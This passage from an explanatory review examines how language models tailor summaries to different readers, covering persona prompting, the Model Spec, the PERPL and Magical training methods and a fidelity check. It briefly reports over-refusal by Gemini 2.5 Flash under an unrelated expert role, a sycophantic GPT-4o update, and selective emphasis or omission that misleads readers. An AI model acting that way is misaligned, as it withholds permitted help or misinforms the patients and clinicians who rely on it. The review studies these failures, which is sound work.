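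FRAME was never combined with an explicit tailoring prompt, so these results don't show whether role-play would still be less accurate if both methods started from the same checked facts. All the tailored summaries in these comparisons came from models released in 2024, which were much weaker than current ones. As in the validation of P-MESA, the human raters were not the intended readers.

Explicit tailoring is still the better starting point for a summary that has to be accurate. Both people and GPT-4o found it more accurate than having the model play the reader. It is weaker at choosing what to include, but that may be easy to improve with clearer instructions.

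### Writing as a teacher

A more recent result seems to favour roles, but it concerns the writer's role. *Persona-Based Prompting* (de Castro, 2025), a bachelor's thesis, used 301 search queries typed by children aged 6 to 13. One prompt told the model to be a friendly teacher explaining the answer to a child of that age. Another added only "For children aged 6-13" to the query, and a third added nothing.

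The teacher prompt produced much easier text. It raised Flesch reading ease, which runs roughly from 0 to 100, by 19 points for Mistral 7B, 12 for DeepSeek-R1 and 23 for Qwen2.5 compared with the version that only named the audience. Naming the audience barely changed the score compared with the plain query, but it led Mistral and DeepSeek to use words that people learn slightly earlier in life.

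However, the teacher prompt also named the children's ages and asked for a "clear, simple, and engaging" answer, so the role itself might have contributed nothing. A fair comparison would have added those words to the audience prompt too. De Castro also didn't check whether the answers were correct.

### Does an expert role improve accuracy?

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic encourage users in their guidance to give a model an expert role, such as tax expert, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *Why You Shouldn't Ask Chatbots to Act Like an Expert*. Someone who wants an accurate summary of the drug trial might therefore start the prompt with "You are a world-class expert in clinical trials."

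Basil, Shapiro and colleagues (2025), in *Playing Pretend*, tested prompts that give the model a role on 198 graduate-level science questions and 300 questions on engineering, law and chemistry. They asked each of six models every question 25 times per prompt. No expert role reliably improved the science answers. On the other questions, expert roles helped only Gemini 2.0 Flash, by up to about 9 percentage points. Matching the role to the subject didn't generally help either.

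Playing a role with little knowledge sometimes lowered a model's scores. On the science questions, o4-mini did worse when it played a layperson, a young child or a toddler. GPT-4o did significantly worse only as the toddler, whose prompt included a belief that the moon is made of cheese. But Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 10 points higher as a young child, which the researchers attributed to a quirk of that model.

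The layperson result suggests that a model told to be a patient without medical knowledge may also reproduce that patient's misunderstandings. The risk is smaller for a summary than for an exam answer because the source supplies the facts, but the model still has to interpret them correctly.

Expert roles can also make a model too cautious. When Gemini 2.5 Flash was assigned the role of an expert in an unrelated field, it refused to answer each question an average of 10.6 times out of 25, usually on the grounds that it lacked the expertise. Playing a budget officer could conceivably discourage a model from explaining medical results in the same way.

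Findings differ across other studies on how much harm expert roles do. Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026), in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, found that a short expert role lowered accuracy on a general knowledge test from 71.6% to 68.0%, and a long one to 66.3%. In one example, Mistral 7B correctly calculated the chance of rolling at least 3 with two dice, but got it wrong when told to be a mathematics expert.

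By contrast, Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) found in *Principled Personas* that expert roles usually helped or made no significant difference. They tested nine open models on 27 tasks, and expert roles did no significant harm on 78% to 100% of the tasks, depending on the model and the role. The two studies used different models, questions and descriptions of the expert, so the conflict isn't surprising. Neither gives much reason to expect that calling a model an expert will make its facts more reliable.

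Expert roles seem to be more useful for style and format. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, long expert roles raised scores for extracting information from a text by 0.65 points on a 10-point scale, and they also helped with writing. Summarising involves both skills, so a writer's role could be more useful for a summary than for an exam question. But a language model gave the scores, and Hu and colleagues acknowledge that some of the gains came from a format that it scored higher.

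Any benefit from assigning a role may come from the instructions that accompany it. *A Tutorial on Prompt Engineering* (2026) recommends specifying what the role should pay attention to, how it should judge the result and what it is responsible for, and argues that the label alone does nothing. For the drug trial, a prompt could ask a medical writer to give harms as much attention as benefits, judge each sentence by whether a nurse could act on it, and make every figure match the source. Deleting the words "medical writer" from that prompt would probably make little difference.

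Irrelevant details in a role can make a model less accurate. When Luz de Araujo and colleagues gave models a name or a favourite colour, accuracy fell by almost 30 percentage points in the worst case. This figure exaggerates the usual effect, because for each task they took the worst result from a group of 12 names or 6 colours. Still, there's no reason to include such details in a role.

### The same role in different words

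Even a suitable role may work differently when the rest of the prompt changes. *Persona Non Grata* (Guerra-Solano and Li, 2026) tested five small open models with 41 roles, including a biologist, a lawyer and people of different ages and religions. It tested them under 48 combinations of role wording, question format and amount of randomness in the answers. The role with the highest accuracy under one combination did not always have the highest accuracy under another.

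They also measured whether the models answered the same questions correctly each time:

instability = 1 − questions correct in all settings ÷ questions correct in at least one setting

Of the questions that the most accurate model, Qwen2.5 14B, answered correctly at least once with a given role, it answered only about 47% correctly under all 48 combinations and got the other 53% wrong at least once. Yet its overall accuracy differed by an average of only 1.6 percentage points between any two combinations. A model's average score can therefore stay steady while the questions it gets wrong change.

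Much of this instability may not come from the roles. Two-thirds of the combinations deliberately added randomness, and the format of the question mattered more than the wording of the role. Requiring a correct answer in all 48 combinations is also a very strict test. Still, with this much instability, one good summary from a role-play prompt is weak evidence that the prompt works.

In *Stable Personas* (2026), models played people with different levels of ADHD symptoms. The role explained about 90% of the variation in how strongly the symptoms came across, and the prompt's wording explained less than 1%. This is compatible with the seemingly opposite result above, which concerns whether a model's answers are correct rather than how the model comes across. A model could sound like a nurse every time and still make different mistakes in each summary.

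The prompt's wording also mattered more when models played someone with moderate symptoms. Their self-ratings averaged 15 if the prompt gave the severity as a number and 21 if it described the severity in words. Many readers likewise have a moderate level of knowledge, such as a nurse who understands percentages but not confidence intervals.

When a role describes a social group, its wording can affect stereotyping. Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, compared direct instructions such as "You are a Hispanic woman" with prompts that asked the model to think of such a person, or gave the same facts as answers in an interview. With the interview format, the models produced fewer stereotypes and their answers were closer to the group's real survey answers. Using a name such as "Ms. Garcia" instead of naming the group also helped. Up to 10.5% of the self-descriptions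 models wrote for Hispanic people weren't in English, although all the prompts were.

These models were describing people or answering surveys, so the results don't show how often stereotypes affect summaries. A stereotype could be harder to notice in a summary because it might only change which facts the model includes. For example, a model playing an older patient might leave out the percentages because of a stereotype that older people dislike numbers.

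### Replacing a role with separate edits

Giving the model a role changes vocabulary, detail, tone and content at once, so it is hard to tell why a particular fact disappeared. *Mapping Personas to Text Transformations* (Sillano, De Russis and colleagues, 2026) proposes replacing the role with a series of named edits, such as simplifying terms or splitting sentences. Each edit has a stated reason, and a writer can check the edit before moving on to the next.

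Their example shows why the checking is necessary. The source sentence said that the total entropy of an isolated system increases over time. GPT-5.4 first played a 16-year-old student and simplified the terms, then played a science journalist and restored precise ones. It kept switching between the two roles as it split the sentence, adjusted the style and added an everyday explanation.

The first edit changed "isolated system" to "closed system", and no later edit changed it back, although the second was supposed to restore terms where accuracy mattered. In thermodynamics, an isolated system exchanges neither heat nor matter with its surroundings, while a closed system can exchange heat. A sealed bottle of water in a freezer is a closed system, and its entropy falls as the water loses heat and freezes. The final version is therefore wrong to say that the disorder of a closed system "always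 increases".

GPT-5.4 also went beyond the named edits. When it was supposed to only split the sentence, it also changed "processes that cannot be undone" back to "irreversible processes", which undid part of the simplification. Naming each edit makes mistakes like these easier to find, but someone still has to compare every version with the source.

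## What should stay the same for every reader, and how can it be enforced?

A tailored summary always differs from its source, so the person checking it has to know which differences are acceptable. OpenAI (2025) addresses part of this in its Model Spec, a public document on how it wants its models to behave, though the rules cover conversations in general, not summaries specifically.

### What OpenAI lets a model adapt

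Each rule in OpenAI's Model Spec has a level of authority. Guidelines, the lowest level, can be overridden implicitly by context, including the user's history. For example, a request to talk like a pirate implicitly overrides the guideline against swearing. User-level rules can be overridden only by an explicit instruction. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) places tone and style among the guidelines and truthfulness and objectivity at user level, because the latter shouldn't "quietly drift based on vibes".

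A reader profile consists mostly of hints, so knowing that the reader is a patient justifies writing "dummy pill" instead of "placebo", but not making the drug sound more effective. For ChatGPT and its other consumer products, OpenAI says that personalisation should never override a rule above guideline level. It encourages companies that build products on its models to follow this principle but doesn't require it.

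The honesty rule covers omissions as well as false statements. OpenAI says a model lies by omission if it deliberately withholds information that "would materially change the user's understanding of the truth". The kidney exclusion in the invented drug trial is such information. But a model that drops it to meet a word limit isn't clearly withholding it deliberately, so a rule about intentions can't prevent that omission, and a nurse who reads the summary is just as badly informed.

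OpenAI also tells models not to steer users to serve the model's own agenda, and says selective emphasis can be a way of doing this. Every tailored summary emphasises some facts over others, so the test is whose purpose the emphasis serves. Opening with the kidney check helps the nurse, whereas burying the dizziness so that a patient will take the drug helps the drug's maker. Someone checking the summary can see the emphasis but has to guess its purpose.

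OpenAI's guidance on sycophancy allows politeness but not white lies that go against the user's interests. A model can gently tell a hopeful patient that only about 5 fewer people in 100 had a fall, but it shouldn't exaggerate the benefit to please them.

Explicit instructions can loosen these rules. In one of OpenAI's examples, a developer tells the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action, and the model complies even though the user may not know about the instruction. In the same way, a drug company could presumably build an app whose summaries argue for its drug. Separate usage policies prohibit some kinds of intentional deception, but they apply to the drug company and don't change what the model writes.

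The rules are also goals, and models don't always meet them. *SpecEval* (2025) cites an April 2025 update that made GPT-4o overly sycophantic. GovAI's *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* warns that there may be no clear test for some of the behaviours developers promise. OpenAI has since published its own tests and continues to revise the rules. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, an August 2026 update clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises.

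### Identical facts, a shared core, or only what this reader needs

These rules don't determine which facts a summary must contain. The strictest answer is to give every reader the same facts and change only the wording, order and tone. Nobody then has to guess what a reader needs, and checking is simple because every version can be compared with the same list of facts. The patient, the nurse and the budget officer would all learn that the drug trial excluded people with kidney disease.

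If every version must contain the same facts, all readers would learn who paid for the trial and how many people took part, whether or not that was useful to them. Keeping nearly every fact made August and colleagues' simplest version twice as long as the original and only slightly easier for newcomers. If a patient asks for less detail, the model has to refuse or cut the same facts from everyone's version. It could put the rest behind a link, but a patient who never opens it would still get fewer facts than a nurse who reads the full version.

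At the other extreme, a summary could contain only what its reader needs. This follows naturally from Sparck Jones's view that no summary suits every purpose. If the reader's profile were complete and accurate, this approach would give the shortest useful text. The nurse would learn about the kidney exclusion, while a budget officer who only wanted the cost per fall prevented would not.

But profiles are rarely complete. If the profile doesn't mention kidney disease, a model might treat the patient's kidneys as healthy and leave out the exclusion. Early kidney disease often has no symptoms, so the patient may not know enough to correct the profile. A request for less detail makes this omission more likely because the model has to drop something, and the patient can't see what it dropped.

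A shared core is a compromise in which every reader gets the same small set of facts and the model chooses freely among the others. Wen, Lee and colleagues (2026) take roughly this position on fact-checks in *Same Verdict, Different Readers*. A rewrite may change the organisation, emphasis, wording and amount of detail, but it must keep the verdict, factual claims, source attributions and necessary qualifications.

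The kidney exclusion belongs in the core of the drug trial because leaving it out could lead someone to take or prescribe the drug on evidence that doesn't apply. Including it costs the budget officer seven words: "The trial excluded people with kidney disease." A patient who asks for less detail would get the core and nothing else:

> Over a year, 15 in 100 people on the drug had a fall, compared with 20 in 100 on a dummy pill. Dizziness made 6 in 100 stop taking it, compared with 2 in 100 on the dummy pill. The trial covered people aged 40 to 65 without kidney disease.

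This version is about a third shorter than the patient's original summary, yet it adds the ages. The patient may still find it too long and want to know only whether the drug works, but someone who says "keep it short" hasn't chosen to leave out the kidney exclusion, because they don't know it exists. It is safer to treat the request as being only about length unless the reader names the facts they don't want.

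Choosing the core is the hard part, because a core that is too long gives every reader nearly the same summary, and one that is too short leaves out facts they need. The trial's funding is a borderline case, since it doesn't affect how a patient should take the drug but may affect how far the patient trusts the result. Some facts may also belong in the core only for certain readers, like the prescription medicines in the smoking audit. Someone who knows the subject should make these decisions. A shared core is still the best of the three options, because it limits the damage from a wrong profile without making everyone read everything.

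### Training a model to rewrite for different readers

Listing the core facts in a prompt makes a model more likely to include them but doesn't guarantee it. Wen and colleagues instead trained a small model specifically to rewrite for different readers. Their method, PERPL, starts with a claim, the evidence, a verdict of "supported" or "refuted", and an existing explanation of the verdict. They used 2,080 claims and gave each one ten invented readers, with random combinations of age, sex, education, news habits and traits such as a preference for careful thought or for intuition. The method has six steps:

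1. Write four versions. GPT-5.6 Sol writes four explanations from the same evidence. The direct version gives the verdict and the shortest sufficient support. The evidence-led one goes through what each source shows, the reasoning-led one explains why the findings lead to the verdict, and the plain-language one uses everyday words.
2. Audit them. GPT-5.6 Luna checks that each version keeps the meaning of the verdict, has support for its claims and doesn't overstate the evidence. If a version fails, Luna quotes the faulty words and suggests a repair. A separate audit checks that the four styles really differ. Sol can revise twice, and the researchers drop the claim unless all four versions pass.
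3. Have simulated readers choose. Another model, Qwen3.8 27B, plays each reader and picks a favourite. It sees the versions in four different orders, and a choice counts only if it picks the same version at least three times. The favourite must also beat the original explanation.
4. Find disagreements. The researchers look for two readers of the same claim who each prefer the version the other rejects.
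5. Train the rewriter. A small model, Qwen3.5 4B, learns to imitate the favourites and then learns from the disagreements.
6. Explore. The trained model writes new versions that needn't follow any of the four styles. The auditor removes the unfaithful ones, the simulated readers compare the rest, and the model trains again on the results.

Step 3 needs repeated choices because the simulated readers often chose inconsistently. In a small test, a choice made from one ordering matched a later choice from another ordering only 59% of the time. With the three-out-of-four rule, the match rate rose to 71%.

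Step 4 separates tailoring from good writing. If nearly every reader picks the same clear explanation, a model that learns from their choices improves its writing in general but not its tailoring. When two readers choose differently between the same two texts, the difference must come from their profiles or from noise in the simulation.

To learn from a preference, the model adjusts itself to lower this loss:

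loss = −log σ(β × [Δ(preferred) − Δ(rejected)])

Here Δ is the change in the average log-probability the model gives each word or word fragment of a text, compared with a frozen copy of the model from before this stage of training. The function σ(z) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−z) maps any number to between 0 and 1, and β sets the strength. Before training, Δ is 0 for both texts and the loss is 0.69. If training raises Δ to 0.2 for the preferred text and lowers it to −0.3 for the rejected one, then with β = 1 the loss falls to 0.47. A second term rewards the model for making the preferred text more likely in absolute terms.

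This formula doesn't measure faithfulness. Only texts that pass the audit can serve as good examples, but the researchers discard the rewrites that fail, so the model doesn't learn from them what to avoid.

### Were the rewrites both accurate and well fitted?

Wen and colleagues tested PERPL on 271 new claims, with ten readers for each claim. They compared it with eight models that received the same material and instructions but no special training. Three evaluator models checked each rewrite's fidelity and, taking the reader's role, compared it with the original explanation. In this table, the fidelity figures use the evaluators' majority verdicts, and the other two columns are averages across the three evaluators.

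| Model | Passed fidelity check | Preferred to the original | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 4B, untrained | 74.0% | 69.0% | 51.2% |
| Qwen3.5 4B with PERPL | 95.8% | 89.9% | 86.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 83.2% | 84.6% | 69.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 97.6% | 79.1% | 76.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 99.1% | 85.6% | 85.1% |

The training clearly improved the small model, and its combined score was slightly higher than GPT-6 Astra's. But it failed the fidelity check on about 115 of the 2,710 rewrites, compared with 25 for Astra, so a fact-checking organisation would have good reason to choose Astra.

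PERPL's lead on the combined score also depends on one evaluator, Qwen3.8 27B, which had simulated the readers during training. Qwen scored PERPL at 86.2% and Astra at 77.8%. GPT-5.6 Luna scored Astra higher, at 96.4% to PERPL's 91.1%, though it may be biased toward the style of another OpenAI model. The third evaluator, GLM-5.3 Flash, scored them almost equally. But when the evaluators compared the two models' rewrites directly, all three chose PERPL's more often.

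The profiles made a difference. The evaluators compared each rewrite with one that PERPL had written for a different reader of the same claim, chosen at random. They preferred the rewrite for the right reader in 41% to 56% of cases and the other in 13% to 21%. In nearly all the remaining cases, their choice changed with the order of the texts. These results show that PERPL didn't just learn to write well for everybody. Munduku used the same kind of control with real readers.

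Training for preference also seems to have reduced accuracy slightly. In a separate comparison with only one fidelity judge, the exploration step raised the share of rewrites preferred to the original from 82.7% to 89.8% but lowered the pass rate from 95.4% to 93.3%. When the researchers simplified how the step chose or used its good examples, the pass rate fell to between 86% and 89%. The preferred examples had all passed the audit, so filtering the training examples evidently doesn't prevent a model from making errors.

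One published example is about a photograph of a zebra born with spots. The versions for two readers attribute the diagnosis, a pigment disorder called pseudomelanism, to a biologist who spoke to *National Geographic*. The version for a man over 60 with little education and a low preference for deliberation states the diagnosis as fact, dropping an attribution that a rewrite must keep under Wen and colleagues' definition. It also uses "melanocytes" without explaining that these are pigment cells, though this reader probably needed the explanation more than the others did.

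No person read any of the rewrites for the study. PERPL's preference scores came from language models simulating readers, and such models predict real people's choices only moderately well. Wen and colleagues plan to collect human preferences next.

### Training separately for meaning and style

PERPL trains one set of weights to handle both content and style. Liao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Magical*, divided the work between different parts of a model that rewrites medical research for the public. They started from LoRA, a cheap training method that leaves a model's original weights alone and adds a small correction to its layers:

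output = W₀x + BAx

Here x is the layer's input and W₀ is its original weights. A compresses x into a short list of numbers, and B expands that list into a correction. The Magical method trains one A for all lay readers and a separate B for each lay style. A is meant to learn to preserve the meaning, while each B learns one way of expressing it.

The styles came from lay summaries in Cochrane reviews and the journals *eLife* and *PLOS Genetics*. The *eLife* summaries are longer than their paired technical texts because they add background, while the summaries in the other two are shorter. A single adapter trained on all three therefore learns from examples that conflict on whether to lengthen or shorten the text.

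To keep the meaning intact, Liao and colleagues trained A to give a technical text and its lay version similar internal representations:

loss = −log [exp(s⁺ ÷ τ) ÷ (exp(s⁺ ÷ τ) + Σ exp(s⁻ ÷ τ))]

Here s⁺ is the similarity between a technical text and its own lay version, each s⁻ is its similarity to the lay version of another text, and τ is a constant set to 0.5. With one other text, s⁺ = 0.9 and s⁻ = 0.1, the loss is 0.18. If the two similarities are equal, the loss rises to 0.69.

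This trains the model to tell papers apart, which is easier than preserving a finding. A lay summary claiming that the drug in the falls trial *increases* falls would still be much closer to that trial than to a paper on asthma, so the loss would do little to discourage the error.

Magical scored better than the alternatives. With Llama 3.1 8B, its ROUGE-1 scores on the three collections were 45.7, 50.4 and 48.8 out of 100, compared with 43.3, 49.4 and 47.6 for the best other method on each. Two experts in medical data analysis also rated 60 pairs of texts without knowing which method had produced each text. They gave Magical an average of 8.2 and ordinary LoRA 7.0, presumably out of 10.

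These results give little evidence of whether the summaries preserved the meaning. A summary can reverse a finding and still get a high ROUGE score, and the experts rated overall quality instead of counting errors. Removing the training on meaning lowered ROUGE-1 by only 0.6 points on average, while replacing the separate styles with one lowered it by 4.5. Most of the measured gain therefore came from matching each collection's style.

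Magical also doesn't choose a style for a reader. Liao and colleagues selected the right one by hand, and when they let the model choose, its choices were close to random. They suggest that a separate system could recommend a style for each reader, but they had no reader data to build one.

A lay summary about pain in newborn babies shows what can go wrong. The source reviewed six studies with 478 babies and found that taking blood from a vein hurts less than pricking the heel, and that giving the baby a sweet solution beforehand reduces the pain further. The summary, produced with ordinary LoRA, claimed that the solution does nothing for the pain of a heel prick. The source suggests otherwise, since the difference in pain between the two procedures was half as large when babies received the solution. A nurse who believed the summary might skip the solution before a heel prick.

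Magical's summary got this right and explained both procedures in plain words, but it described the patients as "newborn babies". The source recommended the vein method specifically for babies born at term, a qualification the LoRA summary kept. A reader who saw only one of the summaries wouldn't have noticed its mistake.

### A worked check

Since training doesn't guarantee a faithful summary, each version still needs checking. Wen and colleagues' audit is a useful model, but it lets different versions draw on different evidence, so it tests mainly whether claims have support and not whether every reader gets the same essentials. Adding a list of core facts fills that gap. Unlike a pipeline that extracts facts before writing, this procedure works on any finished summary:

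1. List the core facts. A model can draft the list, but someone who knows the subject should approve it. Each fact needs its figures and qualifications. This happens once per source, however many readers there are.
2. Look for each core fact in each version. The checker marks it as present, changed or missing, and quotes the words it relied on.
3. Test every added claim. The checker splits the version into separate claims and compares them with the source. A claim that goes beyond the source needs support from somewhere else, such as a medical dictionary.
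4. Repair or flag. The writer makes the smallest correction that works, and the checker repeats steps 2 and 3 on the whole text, because a repair can introduce a new error. After two failed attempts, a person takes over.

The last step differs from PERPL, where the researchers could discard a claim if the repairs failed. A clinic still has to inform the patient, so if nobody is available to correct the summary, the patient could receive the core facts without tailoring.

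Suppose the core of the drug trial has four facts: the result on falls, the share who stopped because of dizziness, the participants' ages and the kidney exclusion. A model writes this for a patient:

> This drug strengthens your leg muscles and prevents falls. In a one-year trial of people aged 40 to 65, 15 in 100 people on the drug fell, compared with 20 in 100 on a dummy pill with no medicine in it. About 6 in 100 people on the drug felt dizzy, compared with 2 in 100 on the dummy pill.

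The check would give these results:

| Item | Result | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Core: falls, 15% compared with 20% | Present | None |
| Core: stopped because of dizziness, 6% compared with 2% | Changed to "felt dizzy" | Correct |
| Core: ages 40 to 65 | Present | None |
| Core: kidney disease excluded | Missing | Add |
| Added: strengthens leg muscles | No support in the source or elsewhere | Delete |
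| Added: prevents falls | Stronger than the source | Delete, since the figures follow |
| Added: a dummy pill contains no medicine | Not in the source, but true | Keep |

After the repairs, the summary would be:

> In a one-year trial of people aged 40 to 65, 15 in 100 people on the drug had a fall, compared with 20 in 100 on a dummy pill, which contains no medicine. Dizziness made 6 in 100 people stop taking the drug and 2 in 100 stop taking the dummy pill. The trial did not include anyone with kidney disease.

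The same check finds problems in two of the three original summaries of the trial. The patient's summary leaves out the participants' ages. The budget officer's summary leaves out the kidney exclusion. It also says that 6% of people on the drug stopped because of dizziness but not that 2% on placebo did too, which makes the drug look slightly worse than it was. Only the nurse's summary includes all four facts in full.

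The checker will make mistakes too. The small model that checked Yu and colleagues' news stories agreed with people in about 91% of cases. At that rate, checking four core facts in three summaries would produce about one wrong verdict, and checking them in a thousand summaries would produce about 350. Quoting the relevant words helps because a person can quickly see whether "felt dizzy" means the same as "stopped because of dizziness". Using different models to write and check may also help, since a model checking its own summary could repeat its misreading of the source.

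### What the check misses

A summary can pass every test and still mislead through its emphasis and tone:

> Good news! Just 15 in 100 people on this drug had a fall in a year, compared with a worrying 20 in 100 on a dummy pill. A mere 6 in 100 stopped because of dizziness (2 in 100 on the dummy pill). The trial covered people aged 40 to 65 without kidney disease.

All four core facts are present and the figures are correct. "Good news", "just", "worrying" and "a mere" aren't claims that the source could contradict, so a claim-by-claim checker won't mark them as false. Wen and colleagues instruct their fidelity auditor to ignore style. A separate check could look for loaded words, benefits and harms presented in different formats, and warnings placed last or in brackets.

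The check also can't detect that a core fact is missing if nobody listed it. The example list omits the margin of error, so the patient won't learn, even from the repaired summary, that the difference could be due to chance.

Asking readers is a more direct way to detect a misleading tone. A clinic could give the cheerful version to some patients and the repaired one to others, then ask both groups how much they expect the drug to reduce their own risk of falling. The two versions contain the same core facts, so if the first group expects a much larger benefit, the wording is the likely cause.
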